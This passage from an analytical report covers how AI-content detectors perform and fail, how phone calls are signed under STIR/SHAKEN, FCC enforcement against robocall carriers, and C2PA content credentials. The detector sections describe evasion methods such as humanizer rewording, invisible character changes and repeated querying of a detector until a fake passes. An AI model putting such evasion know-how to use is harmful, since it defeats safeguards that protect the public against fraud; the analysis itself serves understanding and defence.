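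A base rate of 1% is realistic for phone calls, since slightly under 1% of the records that Li and colleagues studied were malicious. They therefore required a very low false-alarm rate. Software that lets through 99.99% of benign calls wrongly stops only about 10 of the 99,000. Image detectors fall far short of that standard. At the rates that Gemini 3.8 Flash achieved on the circulating images, the platform would get 600 correct alarms and about 1,550 false ones, so 28% of its alarms would be correct.

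Whether that is good enough depends on what the platform does with flagged items. A moderator could review the 2,150 flagged items and find 600 fakes, which is less work than searching through 100,000. Automatically deleting all 2,150 would be hard to justify, because most of them are genuine.

### Small edits and deliberate evasion

Much misleading material is mostly genuine. Yu and colleagues describe a photograph submitted to show that a fire hazard at a storefront was gone. An AI edit had removed two parked vehicles and left the rest of the scene unchanged. None of the 24 models they tested both accepted the original and flagged the edited version. Most of the models accepted both pictures in 17 of the 20 such pairs.

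Honest people also use AI editing tools. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Pangram flagged 64% to 80% of abstracts that an AI tool had only polished, and GPTZero flagged 38% to 49%. Whether these are false alarms depends on what the recipient wants to know. A journal that permits AI polishing but acted on these flags would accuse authors who had followed its rules. Young and colleagues expect a similar problem with photographs as phones routinely retouch them, because a detector would have to distinguish cosmetic changes from those that alter the meaning.

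Other people deliberately evade detectors with commercial "humanizers", which reword AI text to pass as human writing. After such rewording, GPTZero and Pangram missed more than 96% of the AI-written abstracts. *Humanized but Still True?* (2026) tested five other detectors on AI-styled rewrites, and only one separated them from human text with an AUC above 0.8. A cheating student can therefore evade detection fairly easily, while an honest author who used a spelling-and-style tool may have to defend herself.

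Reversal attacks are also possible on text, where an attacker can make human writing look artificial. *Attacking Only Half the Data* (2026) set nine text detectors to flag 1% of human documents and then altered the documents. After paraphrasing, three of the detectors flagged between 14% and 20%. After an invisible change to the characters, one detector flagged 98%.

Image detectors have similar weaknesses. Young and colleagues cite research in which sophisticated attacks reduced the share of deepfakes detected to below 70%, and sometimes below 30%. An attacker who can query a detector freely can keep adjusting a fake until it passes. In Microsoft's own experiments, attackers who couldn't see inside a detector succeeded 41% of the time. Training the detector on the attackers' images reduced that to 2%. The team expects such training to stop less sophisticated attackers, but the 2% rate is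 weak evidence of how well the detector would resist a new method.

They also recommend giving access only to trusted partners, limiting the number of queries and returning a bare "real" or "fake" without a confidence score, because a score would help an attacker measure progress. This seems sensible, but those who most need a second opinion, such as a small newspaper or a parent with a frightening voicemail, probably won't be trusted partners.

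A numerical example illustrates Young and colleagues' paradox about trust in better detectors. Suppose a detector misses 30 of 100 fakes, and a fifth of recipients accept its "real" verdicts without checking further. On average, six fakes get through unchecked. A better detector misses only 10, but if 90% of recipients now accept its verdicts, nine get through. Improvement still helps if trust grows more slowly than accuracy, so it matters how the verdict is displayed. People are less likely to trust a message such as "no known signs of AI" than a green tick.

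### How far the arms race goes

Many advocates of signing say that detectors are in an arms race they can't win. The test results fit that claim, but many of the tests put detectors at a disadvantage. For instance, von Stryk and Keuper deliberately tested each detector as its developers had first published it, using images from newer generators. That is a fair test of software that somebody downloads and never updates, but a company that sells detection can retrain its product whenever a new generator appears.

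Yang and colleagues retrained their detectors on more varied data, which generally improved results on the social-media videos. Adding random subtitles, stickers and similar clutter to the training data alone raised accuracy by around 5%. Delgado and colleagues found that realistic training data mattered more than model size. A system trained on voice clones sent through actual phone calls stayed competitive with systems about 90 times its size.

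Retraining also has limits, because a detector can't learn from a new generator's fakes until someone obtains them. This gives the generator's first users a head start. Poor detector scores don't show how close generators have come to leaving no trace, because a detector may miss traces that are present. On the present evidence, a well-maintained detector can probably stay useful against common tools and careless users for some time. I am much less confident that it would work against a skilled forger who can spend weeks on one target.

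Better voice generators don't help scammers hide suspicious calling patterns from call analytics, because even a perfect voice clone doesn't change how many calls a scammer has to make. Scammers evade the analytics by falsifying numbers or spreading their calls over more of them, and phone companies can respond to that without analysing voices.

Trained investigators can get more out of a weak detector than the public can. Young and colleagues say that forensic experts know how to question a detector's result and how these tools fail. An investigator can look for the original photograph, ask who posted the clip first, and try several detectors of different types. In Yu and colleagues' test, all ten image detectors missed the same 94 fakes, and Gemini caught 45 of those. But the tools' mistakes still overlap a good deal. For 96 of the 600 fakes, at least three quarters of the models in each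 of the three groups tested answered "real". An investigator therefore shouldn't treat matching "real" verdicts from several detectors as independent evidence.

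## How phone calls are signed

Call analytics rate a phone number by its history, which only helps if the call really came from that number. Phone companies use a set of standards called STIR/SHAKEN to sign the caller's number on internet-protocol networks, so that the company receiving the call can check it. The United States, Canada and France require STIR/SHAKEN.

### Why caller ID was easy to falsify

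A telephone network can connect a call without knowing who made it. *STIRred AND SHAKEN* (computers are bad, 2023) explains that each switch passes the dialled number to the next, and the finished circuit carries voices in both directions. Phone companies later added a billing number, which shows the companies along the route whom to charge, and caller ID, which shows the person answering who is calling and how to ring back. The caller ID number doesn't have to match the line the call came from.

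Phone networks let commercial customers with the right equipment fill in caller ID themselves, because businesses have legitimate reasons to choose the number shown. A business with several call centres, for example, wants all its calls to show its main toll-free number. Others send each call through whichever carrier is cheapest and want the same number to appear every time. However, a scammer with the same equipment can fill in a bank's number.

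Internet telephony inherited the problem. Internet-protocol networks set up calls with messages in a standard format, the Session Initiation Protocol (SIP). The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards, borrowed SIP's "From" field from email, where recipients couldn't verify it either. According to the IETF's *Causing a STIR* (2019), engineers soon added a field where phone companies could state the caller's real identity, but other companies had to trust that it was accurate.

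The IETF published a method for signing the caller's identity in 2006, but phone companies didn't deploy it. The method worked well only for identities that look like email addresses, because no recognised authority issued certificates for phone numbers. The signature also covered parts of the message that companies along the route routinely alter, so legitimate calls failed the check. In 2013 the IETF formed a new working group, Secure Telephone Identity Revisited (STIR), which produced a more flexible signature format. ATIS, a telecoms standards organisation, and the SIP Forum, an industry association, then wrote SHAKEN, the rules for how North American phone companies use that format.

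### One call from start to finish

Suppose a dentist's office calls a patient. The office's phone sends its phone company a request to set up the call. The company identifies its customer, for instance by a password stored in the phone or by the physical line. It then checks whether that customer may use the number the phone supplied. Based on the results, it chooses an attestation level of A, B or C.

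Next, the company's software builds a Personal Assertion Token (PASSporT), a short block of text about the call. The table shows the sample from *Personal Assertion Token (PaSSporT) Extension for Signature-based Handling of Asserted information* (Wendt and Barnes, 2019), the IETF standard for these tokens.

| Field | Sample value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| alg | ES256 | The signature method |
| typ | passport | The type of token |
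| ppt | shaken | The token follows the SHAKEN rules |
| x5u | (a web address) | Where to fetch the signer's certificate |
| attest | A | The attestation level |
| dest | 12155550131 | The number called |
| iat | 1443208345 | The time of signing, in seconds since the start of 1970 (here 25 September 2015, 19:12:25 UTC) |
| orig | 12155550121 | The caller's number |
| origid | 123e4567-e89b-12d3-a456-426655440000 | An identifier for the call's origin within the signer's network |

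The 2019 sample wrongly put the time in quotation marks. Wendt and Barnes (2026) correct the error in a draft replacement with the same title.

The software signs all these fields with the company's private key. It puts the PASSporT and signature in the Identity header, a field of the SIP message that sets up the call. Companies along the route should pass this header on unchanged.

Any company that carries the call can read the PASSporT, because it is signed but not encrypted. The FCC's *Call Authentication Trust Anchor* (2026), a proposal for stricter rules, mistakenly describes the first company as encrypting the information and the last as decrypting it with a public key.

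When the message arrives, the patient's phone company fetches the certificate of the dentist's phone company from the address in the PASSporT. It checks that the certificate comes from an approved authority and hasn't been revoked, and then verifies the signature. It also checks that the two phone numbers and the time in the PASSporT match the call, so a scammer who copied the dentist's PASSporT couldn't use it to call other people or reuse it a week later.

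The attestation level isn't checked this way. Wendt and Barnes point out that the level and the origin identifier only carry information from the signer to the reader, who doesn't compare them with anything in the call message. A valid signature proves that the dentist's company chose an A, but not that A was the correct level.

The origin identifier is meant to help investigators trace illegal calls. They can quote it to the signing company, which can look up the customer, gateway or part of its network that the call came from. Wendt and Barnes recommend a new value for every call, so that outsiders can't link one caller's calls. ATIS's *A Framework for SHAKEN Attestation and Origination Identifier* suggests also using the identifier to build up a reputation for each source of calls, which conflicts with changing it every time.

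Finally, the patient's phone company feeds the result of the check and the attestation level into its call analytics software. The software uses these, along with the number's calling patterns, to determine whether to block the call, label it or let it through. A call with a valid signature can therefore still be blocked.

### What levels A, B and C require

The SHAKEN standard sets these conditions for each level:

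| Condition | A (full) | B (partial) | C (gateway) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The signer is responsible for putting the call onto the internet-protocol phone network | Yes | Yes | Not required |
| The signer has a direct, authenticated relationship with the customer and can identify the customer | Yes | Yes | No |
| The signer has established a verified association between the customer and the number | Yes | No | No |

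Level C is meant for a company that has no relationship with whoever started the call, such as a gateway that brings in calls from abroad. The FCC reads the standard as also allowing a C when a company can't meet the conditions for A or B. But guidance from the industry board that governs the system lists a C from the company that originated the call as an example of improper attestation.

A low level doesn't mean the number is false. The dentist's phone company should give the call a B if it hasn't established that the office may use the number, even if the number belongs to the office.

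The "verified association" needed for an A is the hardest condition to pin down. ATIS's framework suggests that a company could keep a list of the numbers each customer may use and reject calls from any others. But the standard leaves each company to decide what counts as a legitimate right to a number, and warns only that a lax company may damage its reputation. Wendt and Barnes define the term differently, as typically a link between a customer and a device, such as an account and its SIM card. That link would show who was calling, but not whether they had any right to the number on the screen.

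In May 2026 the FCC said that some companies were interpreting this condition too broadly, and proposed to specify what satisfies it. Under the proposal, a company could rely on having itself assigned the number to the customer, or in some cases on a special certificate from the company that assigned it. It couldn't rely on a customer's general promise to use only the customer's own numbers.

### Who may sign

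Since each company grades its own calls, the reliability of the grades depends heavily on which companies can get a certificate. An industry board, the Secure Telephone Identity Governance Authority (STI-GA), sets the rules. STI-GA's *Policy Decision Binder* (2026) lists twelve board members, including employees of AT&T, Verizon, Comcast, Google and Microsoft. The Policy Administrator, iconectiv, applies the rules. It approves the certification authorities (11 in April 2026) and maintains the trust list and the list of revoked certificates.

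Before it can get a certificate, a phone company needs a service-provider token from iconectiv. This is a signed statement that the company may take part, and is separate from the PASSporT that accompanies each call. To qualify, a phone company must:

1. have a current Form 499-A, which reports its revenue, on file with the FCC;
2. have an Operating Company Number, a code that identifies it within the industry;
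3. appear in the FCC's Robocall Mitigation Database, having certified that it has implemented STIR/SHAKEN or follows the FCC's rules for limiting robocalls.

Organisations that manage toll-free numbers can qualify in a similar way. The FCC complains that applicants can meet these conditions without anyone evaluating whether they are legitimate businesses.

The company then presents its token to any approved certification authority, which checks iconectiv's signature on it and issues a certificate. Certificates expire, so the company has to present a token again for each new one. A phone company may hire someone else to run the signing software, but under rules summarised in the Federal Register (2025) it must choose the attestation levels itself and use its own certificate.

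On the web, a certification authority checks that an applicant controls the domain name that will appear in the certificate. Phone numbers have no equivalent check. Under ATIS's *Signature-based Handling of Asserted information using toKENs (SHAKEN)* (2026), each service-provider token and the certificate a company gets with it identify a single company code. An approved company can therefore produce a valid signature for any number, including one that belongs to another company's customer. The receiving company can tell from the certificate who signed the call, but not whether the signer had any connection with the number.

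### Calls that lose their signature

The PASSporT travels in a SIP message, and older phone networks don't use SIP. *Secure and Efficient Out-of-band Call Metadata Transmission* (Adei, Madathil and colleagues, 2025) describes how a call loses its signature when it crosses one of these networks. The dentist's company might sign the call and hand it to a carrier that converts it to the older format, which has no place for the PASSporT. The signature stays lost even if another carrier later converts the call back to SIP.

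Calls can also lose their signatures when no old equipment is involved. Phone companies commonly end an incoming call at the edge of their network and start a new one in its place to apply their own routing and billing. This often removes the Identity header. If even one company along the route drops the header, the patient's phone company has no signature to check.

A company that receives an unsigned call partway along the route may sign it with its own certificate. ATIS's framework says the company should then use level C, because it has never dealt with the caller. The dentist's call could therefore start at level A and arrive at level C, the same level as a call from an unknown customer overseas. The new signature still helps investigators, who can ask the signer which company passed it the call.

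The proposed fix is out-of-band delivery, which sends the PASSporT over the internet, separately from the call. ATIS and the IETF approved a standard for it in July 2021. Before converting the call, the carrier uploads the PASSporT to a database called a Call Placement Service, which stores it under the calling and called numbers and sends copies to the other Call Placement Services around the country. When the call arrives without a PASSporT, the patient's phone company uses that pair of numbers to retrieve it, then checks it as usual.

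With this system, the older networks in between don't have to change, but a company that still has the PASSporT must upload it, and the company receiving the call must look for it. Adei and colleagues reported in 2025 that the system was still in early deployment. They also object that the databases hold readable records of who calls whom, and propose an encrypted alternative, Sidecar. In tests, their prototype added only a fraction of a second to call setup time.

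### Callers the signer doesn't know

Even on a modern network, the company that signs a call may not know whether the caller has a right to the number. Suppose the dentist's office rents its number from one phone company but makes outgoing calls through a cheaper one. The cheaper company knows the office as a customer, but it didn't issue the number and may have no record of who holds it. Unless it finds another way to verify the office's right to the number, it should sign at level B. SIP Forum's *Study of Full Attestation Alternatives for Enterprises and Business Entities* (2020) is about arrangements like this.

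One remedy is a delegate certificate, which is tied to a particular number, unlike an ordinary STIR/SHAKEN certificate. The company that issued the number gives the office a certificate showing that the office may use it. The office presents the certificate to the cheaper company, which can then sign at level A. In 2024 the FCC declined to make companies accept delegate certificates, partly because it had too little evidence on the costs and benefits. In May 2026 it asked for comments on whether to require them to.

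Many callers buy their service from a reseller, which buys it from a larger company or another reseller. This causes a different difficulty, because the company that signs the call may know only the reseller it bills. ATIS's framework counts that reseller as the "customer" in the conditions for each level. If the signing company assigned the number to the reseller, it can properly give the call an A without knowing who is calling. If the number belongs to one of the reseller's clients, the reseller should assure the signing company that it can trace the client and that the client may use the number. The FCC has proposed that the company that serves the caller directly should choose the level.

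Both problems can affect the same call, and the FCC suspects that disagreement over how to solve them leads some companies to give levels they shouldn't. The problems also make a B hard to interpret, because an honest business can get one just by buying its numbers and its calling service from different companies. If fraudsters get Bs about as often as honest callers do, a B should barely change the recipient's judgement.

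### What the signature covers

The dentist's phone company signs the call before anyone speaks, because the PASSporT goes out with the request to set up the call. The PASSporT has no field for the caller's voice, words or purpose, so a cloned voice doesn't affect the signature.

The basic PASSporT doesn't include the caller's name either. According to ATIS's framework, the receiving company may get the name it displays by looking up the number in a database. The Governance Authority also recognises an optional extension for signed details about the caller.

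The signature therefore covers a phone company's statement about a number, made for a particular call at a particular time. The man who told Deborah Del Mastro that a cartel had her daughter may have been calling from a number his phone company had assigned to him. If the company had also identified him as its customer, it could have correctly signed the call at level A.

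## Why signed calls can still be fraudulent

On 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's Democratic presidential primary, thousands of voters received a call in which a clone of President Biden's voice advised them to save their votes for November. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, later admitted responsibility. According to a statement by an FCC commissioner, he needed only an acquaintance's help, publicly available software and $150. The calls displayed the phone number of a former chair of the state's Democratic Party, who was working to get voters to write in Biden's name and knew nothing about the message.

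Lingo Telecom, a phone company, put 3,978 of the 9,581 calls on the network and signed all of those at level A. The FCC's *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024), a notice proposing a penalty, describes how the calls reached Lingo. Kramer hired Voice Broadcasting, which used the equipment of Life Corporation, a company under the same ownership, and Life sent the calls to Lingo.

Most of the checks passed. Lingo had certified in 2021 that it had fully implemented STIR/SHAKEN. It put the calls on the network and could identify its customer, Life, which had been with it for 16 years. Any phone company that received one of the signatures intact would have found it valid. An A attestation also requires a verified association with the number. For that, Lingo relied on a one-page form from July 2021, on which Life had ticked a box stating that it would identify its own customers and had a verified association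 with the numbers used. Nobody asked the number's real holder whether Kramer could use it.

Lingo's defence had some basis, because the SHAKEN standard lists a "business agreement" as an example of evidence that a customer may use a number. The FCC answered that a blanket form leaving all the checking to the customer is no evidence about any particular number. Lingo also weakened its case by saying in February that a switch had applied the A-level attestation inadvertently, then in March that the form justified it.

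Under the standard, the calls should have had a B attestation, because Lingo knew its customer but hadn't verified the number. The message would still have been fake even if the attestation had been accurate.

The FCC proposed a fine of $2 million, or $1,000 for each of the 2,000 calls its staff had verified. In August 2024 it settled for $1 million in a consent decree, also titled *Lingo Telecom, LLC* (2024). For three years, Lingo may give an A only to calls from numbers that Lingo itself supplied to the caller. It must collect records that confirm the name, address and line of business of customers who buy the kind of connection Life used, and it may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency. The rule on numbers is stricter than the standard, so some honest businesses that rent numbers elsewhere will get a B from Lingo even if they can prove their right to use them.

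Investigators quickly found the source of the calls. By 31 January, eight days after the primary, the Industry Traceback Group, which traces suspicious calls for the phone industry, had identified Lingo, and Lingo then named Life.

### How many fraudulent calls carry an A

Several organisations have measured how often bad calls get high attestation levels. In its proposal of May 2026, the FCC collected some of these figures from the American Bankers Association, the analytics company TNS, and Numeracle, which sells caller-identity services. TNS (2026) has since published figures for the first half of 2026. Spoofing a number means displaying it without the right to use it.

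| Calls measured | Share with a high level | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Illegal calls | 48% at A | Numeracle |
| Traffic from the most prolific signers of robocalls | 93.4% at A | Numeracle |
| 12,900 calls that spoofed numbers of 47 large banks, retailers and healthcare providers | More than half at A or B | American Bankers Association |
| Calls from invalid numbers, first half of 2025 | About 8% at A from certain large carriers, 57% from other carriers | TNS |
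| Calls from invalid numbers, first half of 2026 | About 1.6% at A | TNS |
| Confirmed spoofed calls, first half of 2026 | 17% at A | TNS |

Numeracle and TNS sell protection against the problem they describe, and the bankers want the FCC to act on it. These interests are a reason for caution, although TNS also reported the lowest figures in the table.

The invalid numbers are the clearest evidence of improper attestation. They include numbers that no company has assigned and numbers that should never make outgoing calls, so an A attestation on such a call must be wrong. The large fall to 1.6% may not be a real improvement, because the 2025 figures covered only "certain" large carriers and TNS does not split the newer figure by size of carrier.

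The other figures are harder to interpret. An A on an illegally spoofed call is always improper, but a B may be accurate, so some of the calls in the bankers' "more than half" may have been signed according to the rules. Numeracle's 48% covers all kinds of illegal calls, including those from criminals who rent a number and correctly receive an A for it. This may explain part of the gap between the 48% and the 17% for spoofed calls, although the two companies probably also used different methods.

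TransNexus, which sells call-signing and robocall-prevention software, publishes monthly data on the calls that hundreds of phone companies receive. The table compares TransNexus' *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from February 2026* (2026) with its *STIR/SHAKEN statistics from August 2026* (2026). The last two rows cover the ten signers with the highest share of robocalls among their signed calls.

| | February 2026 | August 2026 |
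|---|---|---|
| Calls that arrive signed | 44.5% | 54.8% |
| Calls that arrive with an A | 28.4% | 33.8% |
| Calls from the top ten robocall signers with an A | 83.7% | 71% |
| Calls from the top ten robocall signers with a C | Almost none | 27% |

More calls now keep their signatures, and the ten worst signers sign a smaller share of their calls at the A level than before. An earlier figure from the same series, which the credit bureau TransUnion quoted to the FCC, put that share at 89.4%. But the ten companies may change from month to month, so the decline doesn't prove that any of them reformed.

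Some may have switched to a lower level. In August, 69% of the top ten's C-level calls were robocalls. ZipDX, a phone company that investigates robocalls, told the FCC that some companies deliberately choose too low a level so their calls get less scrutiny. The August figures fit this explanation, but one month of data is weak evidence.

### How much an A should move the recipient

These figures allow a rough estimate of the likelihood ratio for an A. According to TNS (2026) in its annual report, 85% of the traffic between the seven largest carriers was signed in 2025, 93% of it at level A. If nearly all of that traffic is honest, and Numeracle's 48% holds for illegal calls, then:

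share of large-carrier calls with an A = 0.85 × 0.93 = 0.79

likelihood ratio = 0.79 ÷ 0.48 ≈ 1.65

A recipient who thought a call equally likely to be honest or illegal would end up about 62% sure that it was honest.

The calculation is only an illustration, because one share describes traffic between seven companies and the other describes illegal calls that may have come through any company. The result also depends heavily on which figures are used. Only 17.5% of traffic between smaller carriers was signed, so even if all of those signatures were at level A, the ratio would be 0.36 and an A would count against the caller. Using TNS's 17% for confirmed spoofed calls instead of Numeracle's 48% would raise the large-carrier ratio to about 4.6. An A is probably better evidence that the number is genuine than that the caller is honest.

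TransNexus's August data allow a better estimate, because all the figures cover calls to the same phone companies. Robocalls made up 3.2% of calls overall, 1.6% of those with an A, 3.8% of those with a B and 7.8% of those with a C. The odds that a call was not a robocall were therefore about 30 to 1 overall and 61 to 1 with an A, a ratio of about 2. The corresponding ratios are about 0.8 for a B and 0.4 for a C.

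These ratios compare robocalls with other calls, which is not the same as comparing fraudulent calls with honest ones. Some robocalls are honest, such as a school's recorded closure notice, and some swindlers call in person. Still, both estimates suggest that an A should change a recipient's judgment of a call only modestly. A ratio of 2 is useful to analytics software that combines it with a number's calling history, but it gives little reassurance to someone who gets an unexpected demand for money. Since the ratio for a B is 0.8, signing the Biden calls at the correct level probably would not have stopped many of them by itself.

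### Robocall volumes since 2019

Phone companies without an exemption had to implement STIR/SHAKEN by 30 June 2021. *Robocalls* reproduces figures from the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, showing that Americans received an average of 2.56 billion robocalls a month in 2025, the most since 2019. The monthly average had been rising for three years, and Americans received 4.1 billion robocalls in December alone. People reported losing $1.1 billion to phone fraud in 2025, with a median loss of $1,835.

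*Robocalls* concludes that call authentication has, "frankly, not been effective". It attributes this mainly to calls from abroad and to older networks that lose signatures, and adds that robocallers have adapted. Call volumes alone can't establish that conclusion, because they include legal robocalls, nobody knows how many calls there would have been without signing, and AI has made convincing recordings cheaper. Signing may also have changed how criminals work without reducing their calls, for instance by pushing them to rent numbers instead of spoofing them. The figures do show that partial signing was not enough by itself to bring the total down.

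### Holding phone companies responsible

Some critics of STIR/SHAKEN think accountability matters more than signatures. The National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group, urged the FCC to focus on requiring every phone company to know what traffic it carries and to block calls of unknown legality. In this view, a signature is useful mainly for identifying a company that can be held responsible for the call.

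American rules already provide several ways to do that. Under the know-your-customer rule, the company where a call starts must take effective measures to keep its customers from making illegal calls. Along the rest of the route, the know-your-upstream-provider rule requires each company to take reasonable steps to ensure that the company handing it calls isn't sending a high volume of illegal ones. Lingo knew a good deal about Life but nothing useful about Life's customers, which shows that the know-your-customer rule offers little protection if companies apply it only to whoever pays the bill.

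To trace a suspicious call, the Industry Traceback Group asks the company that delivered it who handed it over, then asks that company the same question, and so on back to the source. An intact signature can shorten the search. The FCC can then remove an offending company from its Robocall Mitigation Database, after which other American phone companies must stop accepting that company's calls.

The best argument for this approach is that relatively few companies seem to carry most of the illegal calls. ZipDX found that 25 carriers accounted for 80% of the illegal calls it analysed, and 45 for 90%. The database listed 10,872 providers in April 2026. If ZipDX's sample is typical, removing a few dozen companies could do more than improving the signatures of thousands, provided criminals couldn't easily find replacements.

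Sanctioned companies can often keep operating. ACA International, the debt collectors' trade association, complained to the FCC that they reappear under new names. The Industry Traceback Group has found groups of providers that appear to be the same business operating under different identities, and reported that a few companies kept signing calls after losing their certificates. Other phone companies may also keep carrying a provider's calls despite evidence of fraud. The National Consumer Law Center described how phone companies kept carrying traffic from a provider called SK Teleco after repeated tracebacks had alerted them to its scam calls.

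STI-GA, the board that governs the certificates, has rarely used its power to expel companies. Companies need a token to get a certificate, and STI-GA told FCC staff that it had permanently revoked tokens on its own initiative only over unpaid fees or missing revenue data. It revoked others in response to FCC enforcement. In other cases it took up complaints about improper attestation, and the companies fixed the problem and kept or regained their tokens. As far as the FCC knows, STI-GA has never suspended or removed a certification authority. The FCC thinks the board may be too forgiving and may rely too much on formal complaints.

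That record helps explain why an A is weak evidence. SHAKEN's designers expected signers to build reputations, so that other companies would treat a careless signer's calls with more suspicion. A recipient's phone company can still do this in its own analytics. But if careless signers keep their certificates and return under new names after being removed, the company has to relearn their reputations each time.

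Stricter enforcement would also harm some honest companies and callers. A phone company might refuse a smaller rival's calls and claim to be protecting the public. Convo, which provides video relay calls for deaf people, fears that its users' calls will get a C and that phone companies will block them or label them as spam.

### The FCC's proposals and removals in 2026

The FCC (2026) proposed stricter know-your-customer rules on 30 April. CyberScoop reports that it was considering requiring phone companies to verify a new customer's name, address, government ID and alternative phone numbers before starting service.

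In May the FCC proposed much more detailed checks between phone companies. It reasoned that companies can vet one another more thoroughly than their customers because there are far fewer of them. Before accepting calls from another provider, a company would have to:

- collect information about the provider's owners, finances, address and regulatory history;
- check its filing in the Robocall Mitigation Database and any FCC enforcement against it;
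- speak with at least one of its owners or leaders, and look for warning signs such as a virtual office or AI-generated staff photos;
- keep monitoring its calls, and cut it off if the evidence reasonably shows that it is likely to transmit illegal ones.

The proposal also drops "high volume" from the existing duty, so that companies would have to act against any illegal calls. Companies wouldn't have to follow the new rules until at least a year after official publication. Even then, a determined criminal could try to pass the checks by hiring a respectable-looking owner and renting a real office. The FCC accepts that criminals will look for workarounds, but expects the extra cost and risk of discovery to deter some of them.

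STI-GA would have to run similar checks before letting a company sign calls. It would receive information from the Industry Traceback Group and from analytics companies, investigate suspicious certification authorities, and report its enforcement to the FCC every quarter. The FCC asked whether ten business days would be a reasonable deadline for acting on evidence, and whether STI-GA should suspend a company immediately in egregious cases. Speed matters because a company can send an enormous number of calls in ten days.

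The proposal would also forbid phone companies from deliberately choosing an attestation level that is too high or too low, selling a better one, or accepting unsigned calls on internet-protocol networks. The ban on unsigned calls would make honest companies sign more calls, but it would also give dishonest ones a stronger reason to get certificates, so its value depends heavily on how well companies are vetted.

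These measures were still proposals in September, when 49 attorneys general urged the FCC to tighten the checks between phone companies (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). The FCC has since adopted rules on who can obtain phone numbers. On 19 November it voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American numbers (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*). Internet phone companies will need new national-security certifications for direct access, even if they already have it (Telecompaper, *FCC adopts new robocall rules; allows prisons to jam mobile phones*). Such rules could hinder criminals who rent numbers instead of spoofing them, which better attestation would not do.

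The FCC has also continued to expel companies from the network. It removed Belthrough in March 2026, according to TLP's *FCC Releases Final Determination and Removal Robocalling Order for Belthrough* (2026). The FCC notified the company of suspected illegal calls in September 2025, but Belthrough kept transmitting robocalls that impersonated banks and internet providers. The process took about six months, which is too long to stop a campaign like Kramer's.

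Johnson (2026) reports in *The FCC wants consumers to rate their telecom's anti-robocall protections* that the FCC removed 14 more companies from the database on 2 September 2026. Other phone companies had two days to block their calls. The 14 had failed to correct deficient filings, but that doesn't show how many illegal calls they carried. Keith (2026) reports in *FCC Orders Providers to Block Digital Solutions Over Robocall Violations* that in October the FCC ordered phone companies to block Digital Solutions, which had failed both to address suspected illegal robocalls and to correct its filing.

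Counting expelled companies won't show whether enforcement works, because the people behind them may return under another name. Johnson also describes the FCC's planned public scorecard, which would rate phone companies partly on measurable results, including how often they block legitimate calls. Such figures would be a better test if they were published every year, especially alongside the share of illegal calls that carry an A-level attestation.

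### Blocking foreign calls that show domestic numbers

According to *Robocalls*, STIR/SHAKEN can't fully authenticate calls from abroad, so signatures help least with these calls. But the gateway company that brings in such a call knows it came from abroad. If the call displays a domestic landline number, the company has good reason to suspect it and can block the call or withhold the number without checking any signature.

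Finland adopted this approach. Since 2022, its regulator, Traficom, has required phone companies to stop spoofed calls from abroad that show Finnish landline numbers. It extended the requirement to Finnish mobile numbers in October 2023. Mobile numbers are harder to handle because a Finn on holiday in Spain may be calling home from her own phone. Before letting such a call through, the phone company has to check whether the phone is really abroad.

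Britain's regulator, Ofcom, decided in February 2024 not to proceed with call authentication for the time being. It favoured other measures against spoofing, including blocking calls from abroad that show British numbers. This approach avoids the cost of a certificate system and the problem of careless signers, but it gives the recipient no evidence about calls that start within Britain.

Chile instead requires legitimate businesses to identify their calls by prefix. Since August 2025, commercial calls there must use 600 if the customer has a relationship with the caller and 809 if the call is unsolicited. Recipients can therefore tell that a sales call from an ordinary number breaks the rule, but a criminal posing as a relative doesn't need either prefix.

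The effect of border blocking depends on where a country's fraud calls come from and which numbers they display. In Japan, international calls made up about 70% of fraud calls in 2024 and 80% in the first half of 2025, but blocking spoofed domestic numbers would miss any that displayed foreign ones. American phone companies would have to exempt businesses whose overseas call centres legitimately display their American numbers.

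A border block wouldn't have stopped the fake Biden calls, which an American company put on the network for an American customer. Foreign criminals can also get around such a block with a SIM box, a device that holds many domestic SIM cards and makes calls from abroad look like local mobile calls. TNS reports that SIM boxes are undermining trust in attestation in the United States too.

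## How images, audio and video carry signed histories, and how these fail

A phone company signs a call once, moments before somebody answers it, but a photograph may circulate for years while people crop, brighten and compress it. A single signature on the original file would fail after the first change, so the C2PA standard has each program that changes a file add a new signed record to it. The public sees these records under the name Content Credentials.

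Darapaneni and colleagues recount that the coalition behind the standard drew on Adobe's Content Authenticity Initiative and on Project Origin, a joint effort of the BBC and Microsoft. In October 2023 Leica's M11-P became the first consumer camera to sign its pictures this way, and Google, Nikon and Canon have since released devices that can do the same. Audio and video files can carry the same kind of record, though researchers seem to have tested it mostly on still images.

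### One photograph from camera to reader

Suppose a newspaper photographer takes a picture of a flooded street with a camera that supports C2PA.

1. The camera records assertions, which are statements about the picture. These can include the camera model, the time, the location, and whether the image came from a lens or an AI system.
2. The camera's software computes a digest of the picture's data and stores it as another assertion, which C2PA calls a hard binding.
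3. The software gathers the assertions into a claim and signs the claim with a private key held in the camera.
4. If the camera is online, it can send a digest of the signature to a timestamp authority, a server that signs a statement that it saw this digest at a certain time.
5. The software packs the assertions, claim, signature, certificate and timestamp into a manifest and stores it inside the picture file.

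The manifest stores its data in CBOR, a compact binary format, inside a standard container for adding information to media files. The certificates are X.509, the kind websites use.

At the newspaper, an editor crops the picture in Photoshop. This changes the file, so the digest in the camera's manifest no longer matches it. Photoshop adds a second manifest, signed with a different key from the camera's. It contains a new digest, an assertion that the picture was cropped, and a reference to the camera's manifest, which stays in the file. The newest manifest is the active one, which must match the current file.

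A reader can then open the picture in a validator, a program or website that checks manifests. Young and colleagues describe three checks. The validator looks for a signed manifest, checks that the signature is valid and the signer is on a trust list, and compares the digest in the manifest with one it computes from the picture. It can also check the camera's signature on the older manifest. But it doesn't have the uncropped picture, so it relies on Photoshop for the connection between the cropped picture and the original.

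Anyone can delete all of a file's manifests, and C2PA acknowledges that its design does not protect against this. A screenshot also lacks them, because it is a new file.

### What a valid manifest establishes

A manifest records a picture's provenance. Golaszewski and colleagues distinguish provenance from authenticity, which is whether the content truthfully represents real events. If someone reposted the flood picture three years later as news from another town, the manifest would still be valid, although a reader who checked the recorded date might notice that the picture was old.

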